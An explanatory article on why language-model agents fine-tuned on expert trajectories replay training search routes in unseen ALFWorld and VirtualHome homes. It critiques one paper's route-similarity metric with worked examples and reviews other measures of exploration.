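# Why fine-tuned language-model agents repeat their training search routes in unseen homes

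## Searching a simulated home for an object

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model controls an environment through text. The model reads a description of the situation, writes a command, reads the result and writes the next command. Such agents are commonly tested in simulated households, where most tasks start with finding an object, such as a mug, a pan or a remote control. Researchers often prepare a model for this by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on recordings of an expert completing similar tasks. In a new home, agents trained this way may visit places in the order that worked in training, even though the objects are now elsewhere. Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) observed this behavior directly in *Align While Search*.

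### One episode in ALFWorld

Much of the work on such agents uses the ALFWorld benchmark. Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) built it by combining two older systems, TextWorld, an engine for text adventure games, with ALFRED, a collection of household tasks in a 3D simulator. Each ALFRED scene has a matching text version, which language-model agents usually play. The paper's definitions are still standard, but its success rates are long out of date, since current agents finish most of the tasks.

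An ALFWorld episode opens with a list of receptacles, which are things that can hold objects. In one walkthrough from the paper, the agent starts "in the middle of a room" with seventeen of them: six drawers, two sinkbasins, a countertop, a bathtubbasin, a toilet, a garbagecan, and five assorted holders for towels and toilet paper. Each has a number, so "drawer 5" is one particular drawer and "drawer" is its type. The list doesn't include what the receptacles contain. The agent is then given its task, which is to put a clean cloth in the bathtubbasin.

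The agent starts with "go to drawer 5" and finds the drawer closed. It sends "open drawer 5", and the simulator returns the contents, a single candle. The agent closes the drawer and goes to countertop 1. Because a countertop has no door, the agent sees what is on it upon arriving, which is two cloths, a bottle of soap and another candle. It takes cloth 1, which ends the search. It then goes to a sinkbasin, cleans the cloth, goes to the bathtubbasin and puts the cloth down, winning after nine actions. The episode's search sequence is the ordered list of places in its "go to" commands, here drawer, countertop, sinkbasin, bathtubbasin. A repeated route would show up in lists like this one.

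An agent that finishes in nine actions has been lucky. Another walkthrough in the same paper takes place in a room with 31 receptacles, 21 of them drawers. A closed drawer takes two actions, one to reach it and one to open it, so checking all the drawers would take 42. Shridhar and colleagues stopped their training episodes at 50 actions, and *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (2026) uses the same limit, but Bae and colleagues allow only 30. According to *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), a task can involve more than 50 locations, and a key challenge is to guess the likely ones, such as desks, shelves and dressers for a desk lamp. With 30 actions an agent often cannot look everywhere, so the order in which it looks can determine whether it succeeds.

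Each ALFWorld task takes place inside a single room. There are 120 rooms, 30 each of kitchens, bedrooms, bathrooms and living rooms. Bae and colleagues write that their fine-tuned agent reproduces "room visitation sequences" from training. In ALFWorld, such a sequence is mostly the order in which the agent visits receptacles within one room, such as the cabinets, then the countertop, then the fridge.

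### What the agent cannot see

Researchers call an environment like this partially observable. The full state of the room includes where the agent is, where every object is, which containers are open and what the agent is holding. The agent observes only the opening list and, after each action, a line about the action's effect and the place where it now stands. It has to infer the rest from the history of the episode, which a language model typically receives as a growing text of past actions and observations, and from general expectations about homes, such as that apples tend to be in kitchens.

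Finding only a candle in a drawer is therefore useful to an agent searching for a cloth, because the agent can rule out that drawer for the rest of the search. Bae and colleagues point out that the agent must locate its target before it does anything that rearranges the world, so during the search every object stays where it is and only how much the agent has seen changes. An agent that uses its observations should have fewer and fewer places left to consider as the episode goes on.

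The search must also come first, because an agent cannot heat a potato it has not found. Once it has the potato, the rest is comparatively easy, because the microwave, fridge, sinkbasin and final destination are all receptacles named in the opening list. Two kinds of task are partial exceptions. Some ask for two objects of the same kind, which means a second search. Others ask the agent to examine something under a lamp. The agent has to find the lamp too, since it is an object that stands on some surface. In the paper's example of such a task, the agent finds the desk lamp on a side table only after picking up the alarm clock from the desk. In every case, an agent that never finds its first object fails the task, however well it can clean, heat or cool things.

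### The tasks and the two test splits

ALFWorld has six types of task. Shridhar and colleagues divided them as follows between training and two test sets:

| Task type | What the agent does once it has found the object | Training | Seen | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick & Place | Puts it in a given place | 790 | 35 | 24 |
| Examine in Light | Finds a lamp and turns it on, object in hand | 308 | 13 | 18 |
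| Clean & Place | Washes it, then puts it in place | 650 | 27 | 31 |
| Heat & Place | Heats it in a microwave, then puts it in place | 459 | 16 | 23 |
| Cool & Place | Cools it in a fridge, then puts it in place | 533 | 25 | 21 |
| Pick Two & Place | Puts it in place, then finds and places a second one | 813 | 24 | 17 |
| All | | 3,553 | 140 | 134 |

The differences between training and test tasks matter a great deal for the question of repeated routes. Seen test tasks take place in training rooms, but with "different instantiations of object locations, quantities, and visual appearances". In the paper's example, a room has three red pencils in a drawer during training and two blue ones on a shelf during the test. Unseen test tasks are "always in unseen rooms with different receptacles and scene layouts", though the task's pairing of object and receptacle may still be familiar from training.

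Objects can move in both splits, so a memorised hiding place can be wrong even in a room from training. Every receptacle on a memorised route still exists in a seen room, but an unseen room may lack some of them, such as cabinet 9. The types of receptacle recur, though, because kitchens tend to have cabinets and bathrooms tend to have sinks, so an agent can quite easily search the types in the same order in a new room.

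Some later papers use the two words more loosely. Song, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Trial and Error*, and Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *STeCa*, both describe the unseen set as having unseen task variations, which could suggest new kinds of task. In ALFWorld, all six task types appear in all three sets, and the unseen set is new in its rooms. *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* keeps the original meaning.

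ALFWorld's unseen tasks may also take place in very few rooms. *ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019) splits the same number of scenes, 120, into 108 for training, 4 for unseen validation and 8 for an unseen final test. ALFWorld's unseen set is also a validation set. If it uses ALFRED's split, which seems likely, all 134 unseen tasks take place in four rooms, so the success rate on them covers only four layouts.

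### VirtualHome

In VirtualHome, the other household environment in this literature, the hard part is getting all the steps of a task in the right order rather than finding the objects. For *VirtualHome* (2018), Puig, Ra and colleagues first had crowd workers write everyday activities as step-by-step programs. "Watch TV" becomes five steps: walk to the television, switch it on, walk to the sofa, sit down, watch. Puig and colleagues then built a simulator to run the programs in six furnished homes, each with several rooms and an average of 357 objects. Each program already names the objects it needs, and the original simulator had complete information about where they were. It even added missing objects to the home before running a program.

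Wang and colleagues used this material to build a dataset for language-model agents, with 4,920 training examples and 494 test examples. A typical task is to drink some water, and the agent succeeds if the home ends up in a predefined state. Bae and colleagues also test their agent in VirtualHome, which they treat as partially observable. In a home with several rooms, a "room visitation sequence" can literally be the order in which the agent visits rooms, but searching closed containers for one hidden object is much more typical of ALFWorld.

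### Learning from an expert's record

An agent can play ALFWorld without special training, but small models fail at it. Song and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model with seven billion parameters, completed none of the test tasks. After fine-tuning on expert trajectories, it completed 60% of the seen tasks and 67% of the unseen ones. This kind of training may teach bad habits, but it also gives the model most of its ability to do the tasks.

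An expert trajectory records one completed task as an instruction followed by each action and the observation it produced. The cloth episode above could serve as one. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) shows part of a trajectory in the chat format a model reads, with the simulator's output as user messages and the expert's commands as assistant messages. In that example, the expert has to put a candle in a drawer. It goes to the toilet, sees three spray bottles on it, and moves on to drawer 1. For ALFWorld, Song and colleagues used 3,321 trajectories averaging about ten turns each, and had GPT-4 write a short line of reasoning before every action. Bae and colleagues followed this procedure, along with that of Wang and colleagues, to build their own training data.

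Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on these records one action at a time. The model reads the task and everything that has happened so far in the episode, and training slightly adjusts its parameters to make the expert's next action more probable. Training repeats this for every action in every trajectory, usually in several passes. Song and colleagues use the observations only as input, not as training targets, so the model practises choosing the next drawer but not predicting what the drawer will contain. The method is also called behavioural cloning, an apt name because the trained model continues an episode as the expert probably would have.

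During training, the model always reads a history produced by the expert. At test time, the history contains the model's own commands and observations from a room where the objects are in new places.

### A cabinet round in the wrong kitchen

Wang and colleagues print an ALFWorld episode in which a fine-tuned agent has to find two pans. It goes to cabinet 1 and then to cabinet 2, where the observation lists a pan. It ignores the pan, moves on to cabinet 3, and eventually fails. They chose this single transcript to show the advantage of their own method. The agent may have learned the order of cabinets from its training routes, or it may simply have been counting upwards. The transcript doesn't show which, so a made-up case isolates the suspected fault better.

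Suppose the mugs in the training kitchens were in cabinets. In the records for mug tasks, the expert then opens the cabinets in numerical order until it finds a mug, and the fine-tuned model learns to do the same. Now the agent starts in a new kitchen with sixteen cabinets, four drawers, a countertop and two shelves, all named in the opening list. The mug is on shelf 1. The agent finds a plate in cabinet 1, nothing in cabinet 2 and a pan in cabinet 3. This search is sensible so far, since cabinets are a good first guess for a mug. But after finding no mug in cabinets 4 to 8 either, the agent still goes on to cabinet 9. This is route replay, in which the agent repeats a search sequence from training regardless of what it observes in the new home. At two actions per cabinet, it reaches the limit of 30 actions after opening fifteen cabinets, although a single "go to shelf 1" would have found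 the mug.

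## How a repeated training route is detected and classified

One transcript, like that of the agent looking for two pans, is not enough to tell whether an agent is repeating a route, so Bae and colleagues compared a set of test episodes with the training records. For each episode, they measured how much of a training route the agent had covered and checked whether it had succeeded. They report that the agent reproduced its training routes in 84.5% of the search sequences. The comparison is a good idea, but they define a repeated route so broadly that an agent with no memory of the training homes could score nearly as high.

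### The procedure

Bae and colleagues describe the procedure in a supplement to their paper, which appeared in June 2026 at CVPR, a computer vision conference. They start from the list of receptacles that opens every episode. Counting the receptacles of each type turns a room into a row of numbers, such as four cabinets, three drawers, two countertops and one fridge. Room similarity is the cosine similarity between two such rows:

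room similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (√(a₁² + a₂² + …) × √(b₁² + b₂² + …))

Here a₁ and b₁ are the numbers of cabinets in the two rooms, a₂ and b₂ the numbers of drawers, and so on. The result is 1 if the rooms have the same types in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no type in common.

For each test room, Bae and colleagues find the most similar training room. They keep the episode only if the similarity is between 0.935 and 0.965, because they want rooms that are similar but not identical. This range excludes rooms the agent trained in, which would score 1. It also excludes new rooms that don't closely resemble any training room, which makes sense because a training route might be impossible to follow there.

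They then extract the search sequence by stringing together the episode's "go to" commands, and strip the numbers, so that "cabinet 2" becomes "cabinet". The numbers would mean little in a comparison between homes, because cabinet 2 in a new kitchen is a different cabinet. Comparing the result with the search sequence from training gives the second quantity:

trajectory similarity = stops on the training route that the test route covers / all stops on the training route

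An episode is train-like if this fraction is at least 0.33, and deviated if it is lower. Adding the outcome gives four classes:

| Trajectory similarity | Task succeeds | Task fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 or more | Train-like success | Train-like failure |
| Below 0.33 | Deviated success | Deviated failure |

Most usefully, this scheme classifies the route separately from whether the agent succeeds. An agent can repeat a training route and succeed because the object happens to be along it, or search in a completely new way and fail.

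### Two kitchens, worked through

Suppose the training kitchen and the test kitchen contain these receptacles:

| | Cabinets | Drawers | Countertops | Fridges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training kitchen | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Test kitchen | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The numerator is 4×3 + 3×4 + 2×1 + 1×1 = 27. The squares of the training counts add up to 30 and those of the test counts to 27, so the denominator is √30 × √27, or about 28.46. The room similarity is 27/28.46, about 0.949, which falls inside the band. If no other training kitchen is a closer match, the episode stays in.

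The accepted band of similarity scores is narrow. A test kitchen with four cabinets, three drawers, one countertop and one fridge differs from the training kitchen by a single countertop, and its score of 0.984 is too high to qualify. A kitchen with two cabinets, four drawers, one countertop and one fridge scores 0.895 and is excluded as too different.

In the training kitchen, the expert had to put a saltshaker in a drawer. It went to a countertop, then to a cabinet, where it picked up the saltshaker, and then to a drawer. In the test kitchen, the agent has to put a mug in the fridge. It goes to cabinet 3, finds the mug at once, and takes it to the fridge. The training route is countertop, cabinet, drawer, and the test route is cabinet, fridge. The test route covers one of the three training stops, the cabinet, so the trajectory similarity is 1/3, or 0.333. This is just over the threshold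 of 0.33, so the episode is classified as a train-like success.

The agent looked in one sensible place, found the mug and finished. Nobody watching would say it was repeating a route, but the train-like label is almost impossible to avoid in this kitchen. It has only four types of receptacle and the training route includes three of them, so any route that visits two different types is train-like. A route deviates only if it goes to the fridge and nowhere else.

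### What the 84.5% refers to

Bae and colleagues write that in similar rooms with the objects in different places, the agent "persistently reproduces train-time room visitation sequences" in 84.5% of all search sequences, which they give as the sum of 52.7% and 31.8%.

The fine-tuned model behind this result was probably Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, though the paper doesn't name it directly. The same passage examines GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model from OpenAI, and then says that the behavior persists after supervised fine-tuning of the base model. Read literally, this means that GPT-4o-mini was fine-tuned. But according to the supplement, commercial models were used as they were, and a footnote names Llama-3.1-8B as the model fine-tuned for ALFWorld.

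The paper doesn't give the number of episodes either, but the percentages narrow it down. ALFWorld has 134 unseen tasks, and according to the supplement, the agent attempts each task once. Tasks in the seen split take place in training rooms, which score 1 and are excluded, so at most 134 episodes can remain. If 52.7% and 31.8% are both shares of the remaining episodes, the total must be either 110 (58 and 35 episodes) or 129 (68 and 41), because no other total up to 134 gives those percentages after rounding. With 110 episodes, the ordinary sampling error on the combined 84.5% is about seven percentage points in either direction. The real uncertainty is larger because many of the episodes share a room.

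The two parts of the sum, 52.7% and 31.8%, appear to be the train-like successes and train-like failures of the four-class scheme, but it's unclear from the text which is which. The statement that "over 50% of failures" occur with train-like sequences could be a loose way of saying that 52.7% of all episodes were train-like failures. The accompanying chart, according to its caption, breaks down the agent's failures, which would make both figures shares of the failed episodes alone. But the scheme has only one class of train-like failure, so it's unclear how two parts of the failures could both be train-like. The figures fit the scheme better as shares of all the search sequences, which is how the text describes them.

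The 52.7% are probably successes, judging by the agent's overall success rate. Bae and colleagues list a success rate of 71.6% for the fine-tuned agent on the unseen tasks, which is 96 of 134. If the 52.7% were failures and there were 110 episodes, only 35 train-like episodes succeeded. Even if all 17 deviated episodes and all 24 excluded tasks also succeeded, the total would be 76, and with 129 episodes it would be lower still. If the 52.7% are successes, the total with 110 episodes could be as high as 58 + 17 + 24 = 99, which is consistent with 96. This inference isn't certain, because the table credits the 71.6% to earlier work, which may have used a different agent from the one whose routes Bae and colleagues classified.

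Depending on the order, the agent completed either 62% of the episodes in which it supposedly repeated a route (if the 52.7% are successes) or only 38% (if they are failures).

Neither number shows that repeating a route makes an agent fail, because the text doesn't give the outcomes of the deviated episodes, which are the remaining 15.5%. The statement that over half of the failures were train-like doesn't show it either. Train-like episodes make up 84.5% of all episodes, so they would account for about 84.5% of the failures even if the route had no effect on success. Repeated routes would be linked to failure only if their share of the failures were higher than that. In the likelier case, with 110 episodes and 35 train-like failures, that would mean six or fewer of the 17 deviated episodes failed. If seven or more failed, the agent did better when it repeated a training route.

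### An agent that searches at random

At a threshold of 0.33, an agent has to cover about one in three stops on a training route. That is one stop for a route of three, two for a route of four to six, and three for a route of seven to nine.

To see how easy this is, imagine a kitchen with ten types of receptacle and a training route through three of them. An agent without any training picks types at random, never visiting the same type twice. The chance that its first pick is off the training route is 7/10, and the chance that its second is off the route as well is 6/9. Both picks therefore miss the route 47% of the time, and in the other 53% the episode is train-like. The chance rises quickly from there:

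| Types visited | Chance of a train-like label |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 53% |
| 3 | 71% |
| 4 | 83% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 8 or more | 100% |

After visiting four types, the random agent is train-like about as often as the agent that Bae and colleagues tested, though this is a coincidence because the kitchen is invented. If the training route covers five of the ten types and two have to match, the random agent is train-like 74% of the time after four visits. Because random search gets the label this often, the label is weak evidence of memory. Real agents' routes will overlap with the expert's even more, because they look for mugs in cabinets and soap near sinks, as the expert did, instead of searching at random.

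The table also shows why failures would tend to be train-like. A failed search continues until the agent runs out of actions, so it is longer than one that succeeds early. With 30 actions, it can include up to fifteen closed receptacles. Each further stop can raise the trajectory similarity but never lower it. In the invented kitchen, an agent that finds its object in the second type it tries has a 53% chance of being labelled train-like, while one that has tried eight types without success is certain to be. Someone who looked only at the four classes could easily conclude that the repeated route had caused the failure, when in fact the failure had made the search long enough to be labelled train-like.

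Some overlap comes from the task, because the search sequence contains all of an episode's "go to" commands, including those the agent sends after finding the object. In the bathroom episode with the cloth, the route was drawer, countertop, sinkbasin, bathtubbasin, but the agent made the last two stops only to wash the cloth and put it down. If an agent does the same task in another bathroom and finds the cloth in a cabinet, its route is cabinet, sinkbasin, bathtubbasin. The two agents looked in different places for the cloth, but the second route covers two of the four training stops, so the episode counts as train-like with a similarity of 0.5. Similarly, the route for a heating task will almost always include the microwave, and the route for a cooling task will almost always include the fridge.

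The outcome has a similar problem. Bae and colleagues use task success to define the four classes, but elsewhere in the supplement they measure success by whether the agent located the right object. If the classes depend on the whole task, some failures may have nothing to do with the search, such as when an agent finds a potato but fails to heat it.

### What it means to cover a route

The supplement defines trajectory similarity in words, as the fraction of the training sequence "covered by" the test sequence, and gives no formula. There are at least three ways to compute it. One could list the types on the training route and ask how many of them the test route includes. One could instead count every stop, so that a training route through six cabinets needs six cabinet visits to cover it. Or one could count only stops that come in the same order on both routes, with other stops allowed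 in between. The choice can change the label:

| Training route | Test route | Types | Every stop, in any order | Stops in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countertop, cabinet, drawer | Drawer, cabinet, countertop | 3/3, train-like | 3/3, train-like | 1/3, train-like |
| Six cabinets, then countertop | Countertop, cabinet | 2/2, train-like | 2/7, deviated | 1/7, deviated |

In the first row, the agent visits the training stops in exactly the reverse order, yet the episode counts as train-like under even the strictest of the three methods, because one matching stop out of three is enough. This is a serious gap in a study of whether agents repeat an order. The second row shows that the choice of method matters most for long runs of the same receptacle. Such runs are common in ALFWorld, where an expert may open many drawers or cabinets before finding the object.

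It is also unclear which training route Bae and colleagues compare with. Their data follow the recipe of Song and colleagues, who used 3,321 expert trajectories. If these are spread over ALFRED's 108 training scenes, each room has about thirty. A room's trajectories all open with the same list of receptacles, so they match a test room equally well, but they contain different searches for different objects. If the comparison takes the best match among thirty routes, almost any search will resemble one of them. If it uses a single route, the result depends on how the researchers chose that route.

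Even a single task in one room has more than one correct route. For each combination of task, object, destination and scene in ALFRED, Shridhar and colleagues generated three demonstrations with random starting positions for the agent and objects, so the three routes can differ a lot. A model trained on them may learn something closer to a general habit, such as trying countertops before drawers, than to a route it could replay stop by stop. Such a habit might still be harmful, but it's a different fault from replaying a memorised sequence, and this measure can't distinguish the two.

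### Which rooms count as similar

Room similarity has two weaknesses. Cosine similarity compares only the proportions of receptacle types, so a kitchen with twice as many of each type as another scores 1 and is excluded as identical. The most numerous types also dominate the score. For example, 21 of the 31 receptacles in the ALFWorld room are drawers. Suppose the other ten are all of different types, and a second room has 21 drawers and ten other receptacles, also all of different types and none of a type found in the first. The rooms share only drawers, but their similarity is 441/451, or 0.978, which is above the band, so they are excluded as too similar.

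The comparison also depends on very few rooms. ALFWorld's receptacles are fixed in place, so all tasks in one test room have the same best match, and the filter keeps or drops them together. If the unseen tasks come from ALFRED's four unseen validation scenes, as seems likely, the 84.5% comes from at most four test rooms. An agent's odd habit in one of those rooms could noticeably change the result.

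Bae and colleagues define the seen set for this experiment as having "Rooms and object locations identical to training", but in ALFWorld's own seen split, Shridhar and colleagues changed the object locations. Elsewhere, the supplement says that the tests use the standard splits. Both descriptions can be true only if the experiment used a separate seen set, perhaps made up of training tasks. In such a set, repeating the training route leads straight to the object, so success would show only that the agent remembers the route. In ALFWorld's own split, the same route may lead to an empty drawer, and following it anyway would be a sign of the suspected fault. The 84.5% is unaffected because the room filter removes training rooms under either definition.

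### Controls that would separate memory from ordinary search

Some of these problems can be fixed without running new episodes. The simplest fix is to shuffle the training routes for the same type of task between rooms and compute the trajectory similarity again, so that each test route is compared with routes it shouldn't resemble. If 80% of the episodes are still train-like when measured against a route from an unrelated room, then the agent's memory of the matching room can explain only the remaining 4.5 points. Shuffling the stops within each route would likewise show whether their order matters. Bae and colleagues use a default threshold of 0.33, and results at 0.5, 0.75 and 1 would show how many episodes reproduce most of a route and how many reproduce only part of it.

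One way to compare searches of different lengths fairly is to cut every route off at the same point, say after the first four stops, and to leave out everything after the agent picks up its object. Failed searches would then have no more chances to match a training route than successful ones, and later trips to the sink or the microwave would not count. If failed searches still resembled training routes more than successful ones did, the link between repeated routes and failure would be much more convincing.

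A further control is the same Llama model without fine-tuning, since it never saw the training routes. In another experiment, which gave the models high-level plans, Bae and colleagues report that it completed 46.2% of the tasks, against 81.3% for a fine-tuned version. If its routes resembled the training routes almost as often as the fine-tuned model's did, most of the overlap would come from the layout of the homes and from common sense. There is some reason to expect this, since Bae and colleagues found GPT-4o-mini repetitive without any fine-tuning, judging by the variety of its actions and the number of distinct sequences it produced. A cleaner design would train two copies of one model on the same rooms and tasks, with the expert searching countertops first in one set of records and cabinets first in the other. If each copy then kept to its own order in new homes, the order must have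 come from the training records.

*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* compared trained and untrained agents and found a related dependence on training. It made small changes to the interfaces of 16 test environments, such as renaming commands, but left the tasks the same. Agents fine-tuned on trajectories did much worse after the change, while agents without that training were largely unaffected, which shows that the new interface was not simply harder to use. The experiment gives no evidence about the order in which agents search, but the same design would work for routes if researchers changed the positions of objects instead of the names of commands.

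Researchers could check whether an agent remembers a training room by testing it there twice, once with the mug in its old place, say cabinet 3, and once with only the mug moved, for instance to a shelf. Because the room and its receptacle numbers stay the same, they would not need to remove the numbers or measure room similarity. An agent that remembers the room will head for cabinet 3 more often than for the other cabinets, although nothing in the opening list favours it. ALFWorld's seen split comes close to this test, but it also changes the number and appearance of objects. Moving only the mug would not show whether the agent uses what it sees on the way. Until the agent reaches a place where the two versions of the room differ, it receives the same observations in both, so even a perfect searcher would start with the same stops. To test this, the researchers would also have to change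 what the agent finds at those first stops, for instance by putting cups on the first shelf it passes, and check whether it then searches the other shelves sooner.

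## Other measures of exploration and what they miss

To compute trajectory similarity, researchers need the training routes, which they often don't have. More common measures use only the test episodes. They include how often the agent succeeds, how much its actions vary, how much of the home it uncovers and how often it retraces its steps. An agent could follow the same route in every home and still score well on most of these measures.

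### Success in seen and unseen rooms

An agent that has memorised its training rooms should do worse in new ones. Bae and colleagues list two baseline agents trained with supervised fine-tuning alone, and both do worse in new rooms. The ALFWorld agent completes 79.3% of seen tasks and 71.6% of unseen ones, a gap of 7.7 points. The VirtualHome agent completes 64.9% and 57.7%, a gap of 7.2 points.

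The ALFWorld gap may be due to chance. The two rates correspond to 111 of 140 seen tasks and 96 of 134 unseen tasks. With so few tasks, the sampling error on the difference is about ten points in either direction. Two other trained agents in the same comparison did better on the unseen tasks than on the seen ones, as did Song and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama-2 agent.

The two sets also differ in their mix of tasks. Heating tasks, for example, make up 11% of the seen set and 17% of the unseen set. An agent that completes 95% of Pick & Place tasks, 55% of Heat & Place tasks and 77% of the rest, whatever the room, would score 79.0% on the seen set and 76.4% on the unseen set, so the mix alone can produce a third of the observed gap. Some new rooms may also be harder to search. If all the unseen tasks take place in four rooms, one room with twenty drawers could noticeably lower the score even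 of an agent that remembers nothing about its training rooms.

The VirtualHome gap has little to do with search. According to the supplement by Bae and colleagues, the agent is given the object locations. It must then write a program that runs without errors and reaches the goal.

Conversely, an agent can always replay routes and have no gap, because ALFWorld moves the objects in seen rooms too. Suppose an agent always checks the countertops, then the cabinets, then the drawers, and reaches the object in time in 75% of both seen and unseen tasks. Its gap is zero, although it never uses an observation to decide where to look next.

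Success rate is a rough measure of how well an agent searches. Bae and colleagues tested a version of their agent that picks at random among the places it has not yet explored. It still succeeded 74.6% of the time, compared with 87.4% for their full method. The difference in steps was proportionally larger, with random search averaging 19.8 and the full method 13.8.

### The variety of an agent's actions

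Another approach is to run an agent in many different homes and check whether it keeps doing the same things. Bae and colleagues pooled the actions from all runs and computed their entropy:

action entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Here p₁ is the share of all actions that are one particular action, such as "go to cabinet 1", p₂ is the share for a second action, and so on. The entropy is zero if the agent always takes the same action, and it rises as the agent spreads its actions over more options. This entropy of actions is separate from the entropy of the agent's belief about where the object is. They also computed the distinct-trajectory ratio, which is the number of different action sequences divided by the number of runs. If 100 runs produce 21 different sequences, the ratio is 0.21.

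GPT-4o-mini had an action entropy of 1.94 and a ratio of 0.21, compared with 3.11 and 0.5 for the paper's own method. The paper doesn't give the base of the logarithm. With natural logarithms, these entropies correspond to about seven and 22 equally frequent actions. With base 2, they correspond to about four and nine.

GPT-4o-mini was not fine-tuned on expert searches, so fine-tuning can't be the only source of repetition. A model may also repeat itself because it follows an example in its prompt, checks numbered cabinets in ascending order, or strongly associates mugs with certain places. Some repetition is sensible. If most homes kept their mugs in cabinets, a good searcher would start there every time. Bae and colleagues give no entropy or ratio for the fine-tuned model, so it's unclear whether fine-tuning made the searches more repetitive or less.

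Neither the distinct-trajectory ratio nor action entropy reliably detects a fixed route. Consider an agent that follows one route through fifteen places until it finds the object. Over thirty runs, the object is in each place twice. If we count only "go to" commands, the agent produces fifteen different sequences, each the beginning of the same route. Its distinct-trajectory ratio is 15/30, or 0.5, the same as that of the paper's method. Its action entropy is 2.54 with natural logarithms, well above GPT-4o-mini's 1.94. An agent that replays one route every time would therefore appear more exploratory than GPT-4o-mini on both measures.

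Random wandering scores higher still. An agent that visits five of twenty places at random can do so in 1,860,480 different orders, so almost every run is different and the ratio is close to 1. Its action entropy is about 3.0, nearly as high as the paper's method.

Part of that method's advantage may come from how it handles numbered receptacles. It chooses a type, such as cabinet, then picks a cabinet at random. If "cabinet 2" and "cabinet 7" were counted as different actions, this step alone would raise both scores. There are 720 orders for visiting three of ten cabinets, but an agent that always counts up from cabinet 1 uses only one of them.

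### How much of the home an agent discovers

Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, took the task away altogether. They placed agents in an environment, asked them to explore freely for up to 100 steps, and measured how much they found. For each environment, they extracted a list of checkpoints from the simulator's internal state. The checkpoints are locations, objects (which in ALFWorld include the receptacles) and possible actions, such as opening a drawer or switching on a lamp. The score is called Exploration Checkpoint Coverage:

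coverage = checkpoints the agent reached / all checkpoints

A program decides which checkpoints the agent has reached by matching text in the simulator's observations. An action counts once the agent has carried it out successfully. Suppose a bedroom has 40 checkpoints: the room itself, 20 objects and receptacles, and 19 actions. An agent that comes across nine of the objects and receptacles and carries out two of the actions has reached 1 + 9 + 2 = 12 checkpoints, or 30% coverage.

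Ye and colleagues tested models in ALFWorld and two other text environments, ScienceWorld, where agents carry out science experiments, and TextCraft, a crafting game. They tested two of the models again after reinforcement learning that rewarded only completed tasks:

| Model | Steps taken in ALFWorld | Coverage in ALFWorld | Average coverage in all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.8 | 19.3% | 22.2% |
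| Qwen2.5-7B, after task-reward training | 11.8 | 11.2% | 12.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.2 | 35.5% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, after task-reward training | 35.5 | 32.8% | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61.9 | 96.8% | 89.5% |

Ye and colleagues highlight the fall in Qwen3-4B's average coverage from 28.5% to 18.8%, but very little of it comes from household search. Coverage fell by only 2.7 points in ALFWorld, the household environment, compared with 16.4 in ScienceWorld and 9.8 in TextCraft. Both trained models also learned from rewards rather than expert demonstrations. The result supports the idea that training an agent only to complete tasks can narrow its exploration, but it doesn't show that supervised fine-tuning has this effect.

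The number of steps matters too, because the same fall in coverage can have different causes. After training, Qwen2.5-7B gave up much sooner, but it gained 0.95 points of coverage per step instead of 0.52. Qwen3-4B took almost twice as many steps as before and covered slightly less, so its coverage per step halved. Only Qwen3-4B's behavior looked like that of an agent revisiting places it had already seen.

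An early stop may reflect the lack of a task rather than a failure to explore. In one of the paper's examples, a model trained only on tasks starts in a bedroom with nine receptacles and immediately answers "done", so its coverage is zero. It had always had a task in training and may not have known what to do without one. Training raised direct success on ALFWorld tasks from 30.9% to 84.6% for Qwen3-4B and from 54.4% to 94.4% for Qwen2.5-7B, even as the models' coverage fell.

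Coverage can overrate or underrate an agent's search. An agent that opens every receptacle in a memorised order can get a very high score, while one that correctly guesses where the mug is and stops there gets a low score because most of the room remains unexplored. Coverage also gives a lot of weight to handling objects. If five of the 19 actions in the imagined bedroom are opening drawers, an agent that has located every object by looking everywhere and opening everything, but never picks anything up, scores only 26/40, or 65%.

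Ye and colleagues also found that, in failed task episodes, 63.4% of the actions of the model trained only on tasks were repeats. This is mostly a different fault from route replay. In their example, the agent has already found the mug and tries to cool it while standing away from the fridge. It sends the same command five times in a row, which no training route would include, and each time the simulator returns a message that nothing happens.

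Their test with relocated objects is more relevant. They took the 274 standard ALFWorld tasks and randomly moved the target objects to other receptacles, keeping every task solvable. The model trained only on tasks did substantially worse on this and two other altered versions. It could have memorised where objects were in training, but it could also have relied on common sense about where objects belong, since random placement often puts them in unlikely places. A model that had never seen the training homes might therefore do worse too. Moving objects only to other plausible places would be a fairer test of memorisation.

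### Counting steps that lead nowhere

*Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) judges an agent step by step, without comparing its route to an ideal one. The agent moves around a grid whose layout it discovers as it goes. Some cells contain parts of a task, which the agent has to complete in a certain order, so if it reaches a part too early, it has to come back later. The parts have random names such as D7UX so that general knowledge, about kitchens for example, doesn't help.

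At every step, the metric starts from the places where the agent could usefully go. Exploring means looking for new parts of the task, and exploiting means returning to a known part that is ready to complete:

| Situation | Useful destinations | A bad step counts as |
|---|---|---|
| No known part is ready | Unvisited cells | An exploration error |
| The final goal is ready | The goal | An exploitation error |
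| Other parts are ready, and no unvisited cells remain | Those parts | An exploitation error |
| Other parts are ready, and unvisited cells remain | Either | Both errors |

A step is an error if it neither reaches a useful destination nor brings the agent closer to one. Under this rule alone, an agent with destinations on both sides could walk back and forth forever without making an error, because every step brings it closer to one of them. Park and colleagues therefore keep a "stale score" for the stretch since the agent last entered a new cell or completed a part. The score is the total number of closed loops, crossings of the same connection beyond the second, and visits to the same cell beyond the second. When there are several destinations, a step that raises this score is an error even if it brings the agent closer to one of them.

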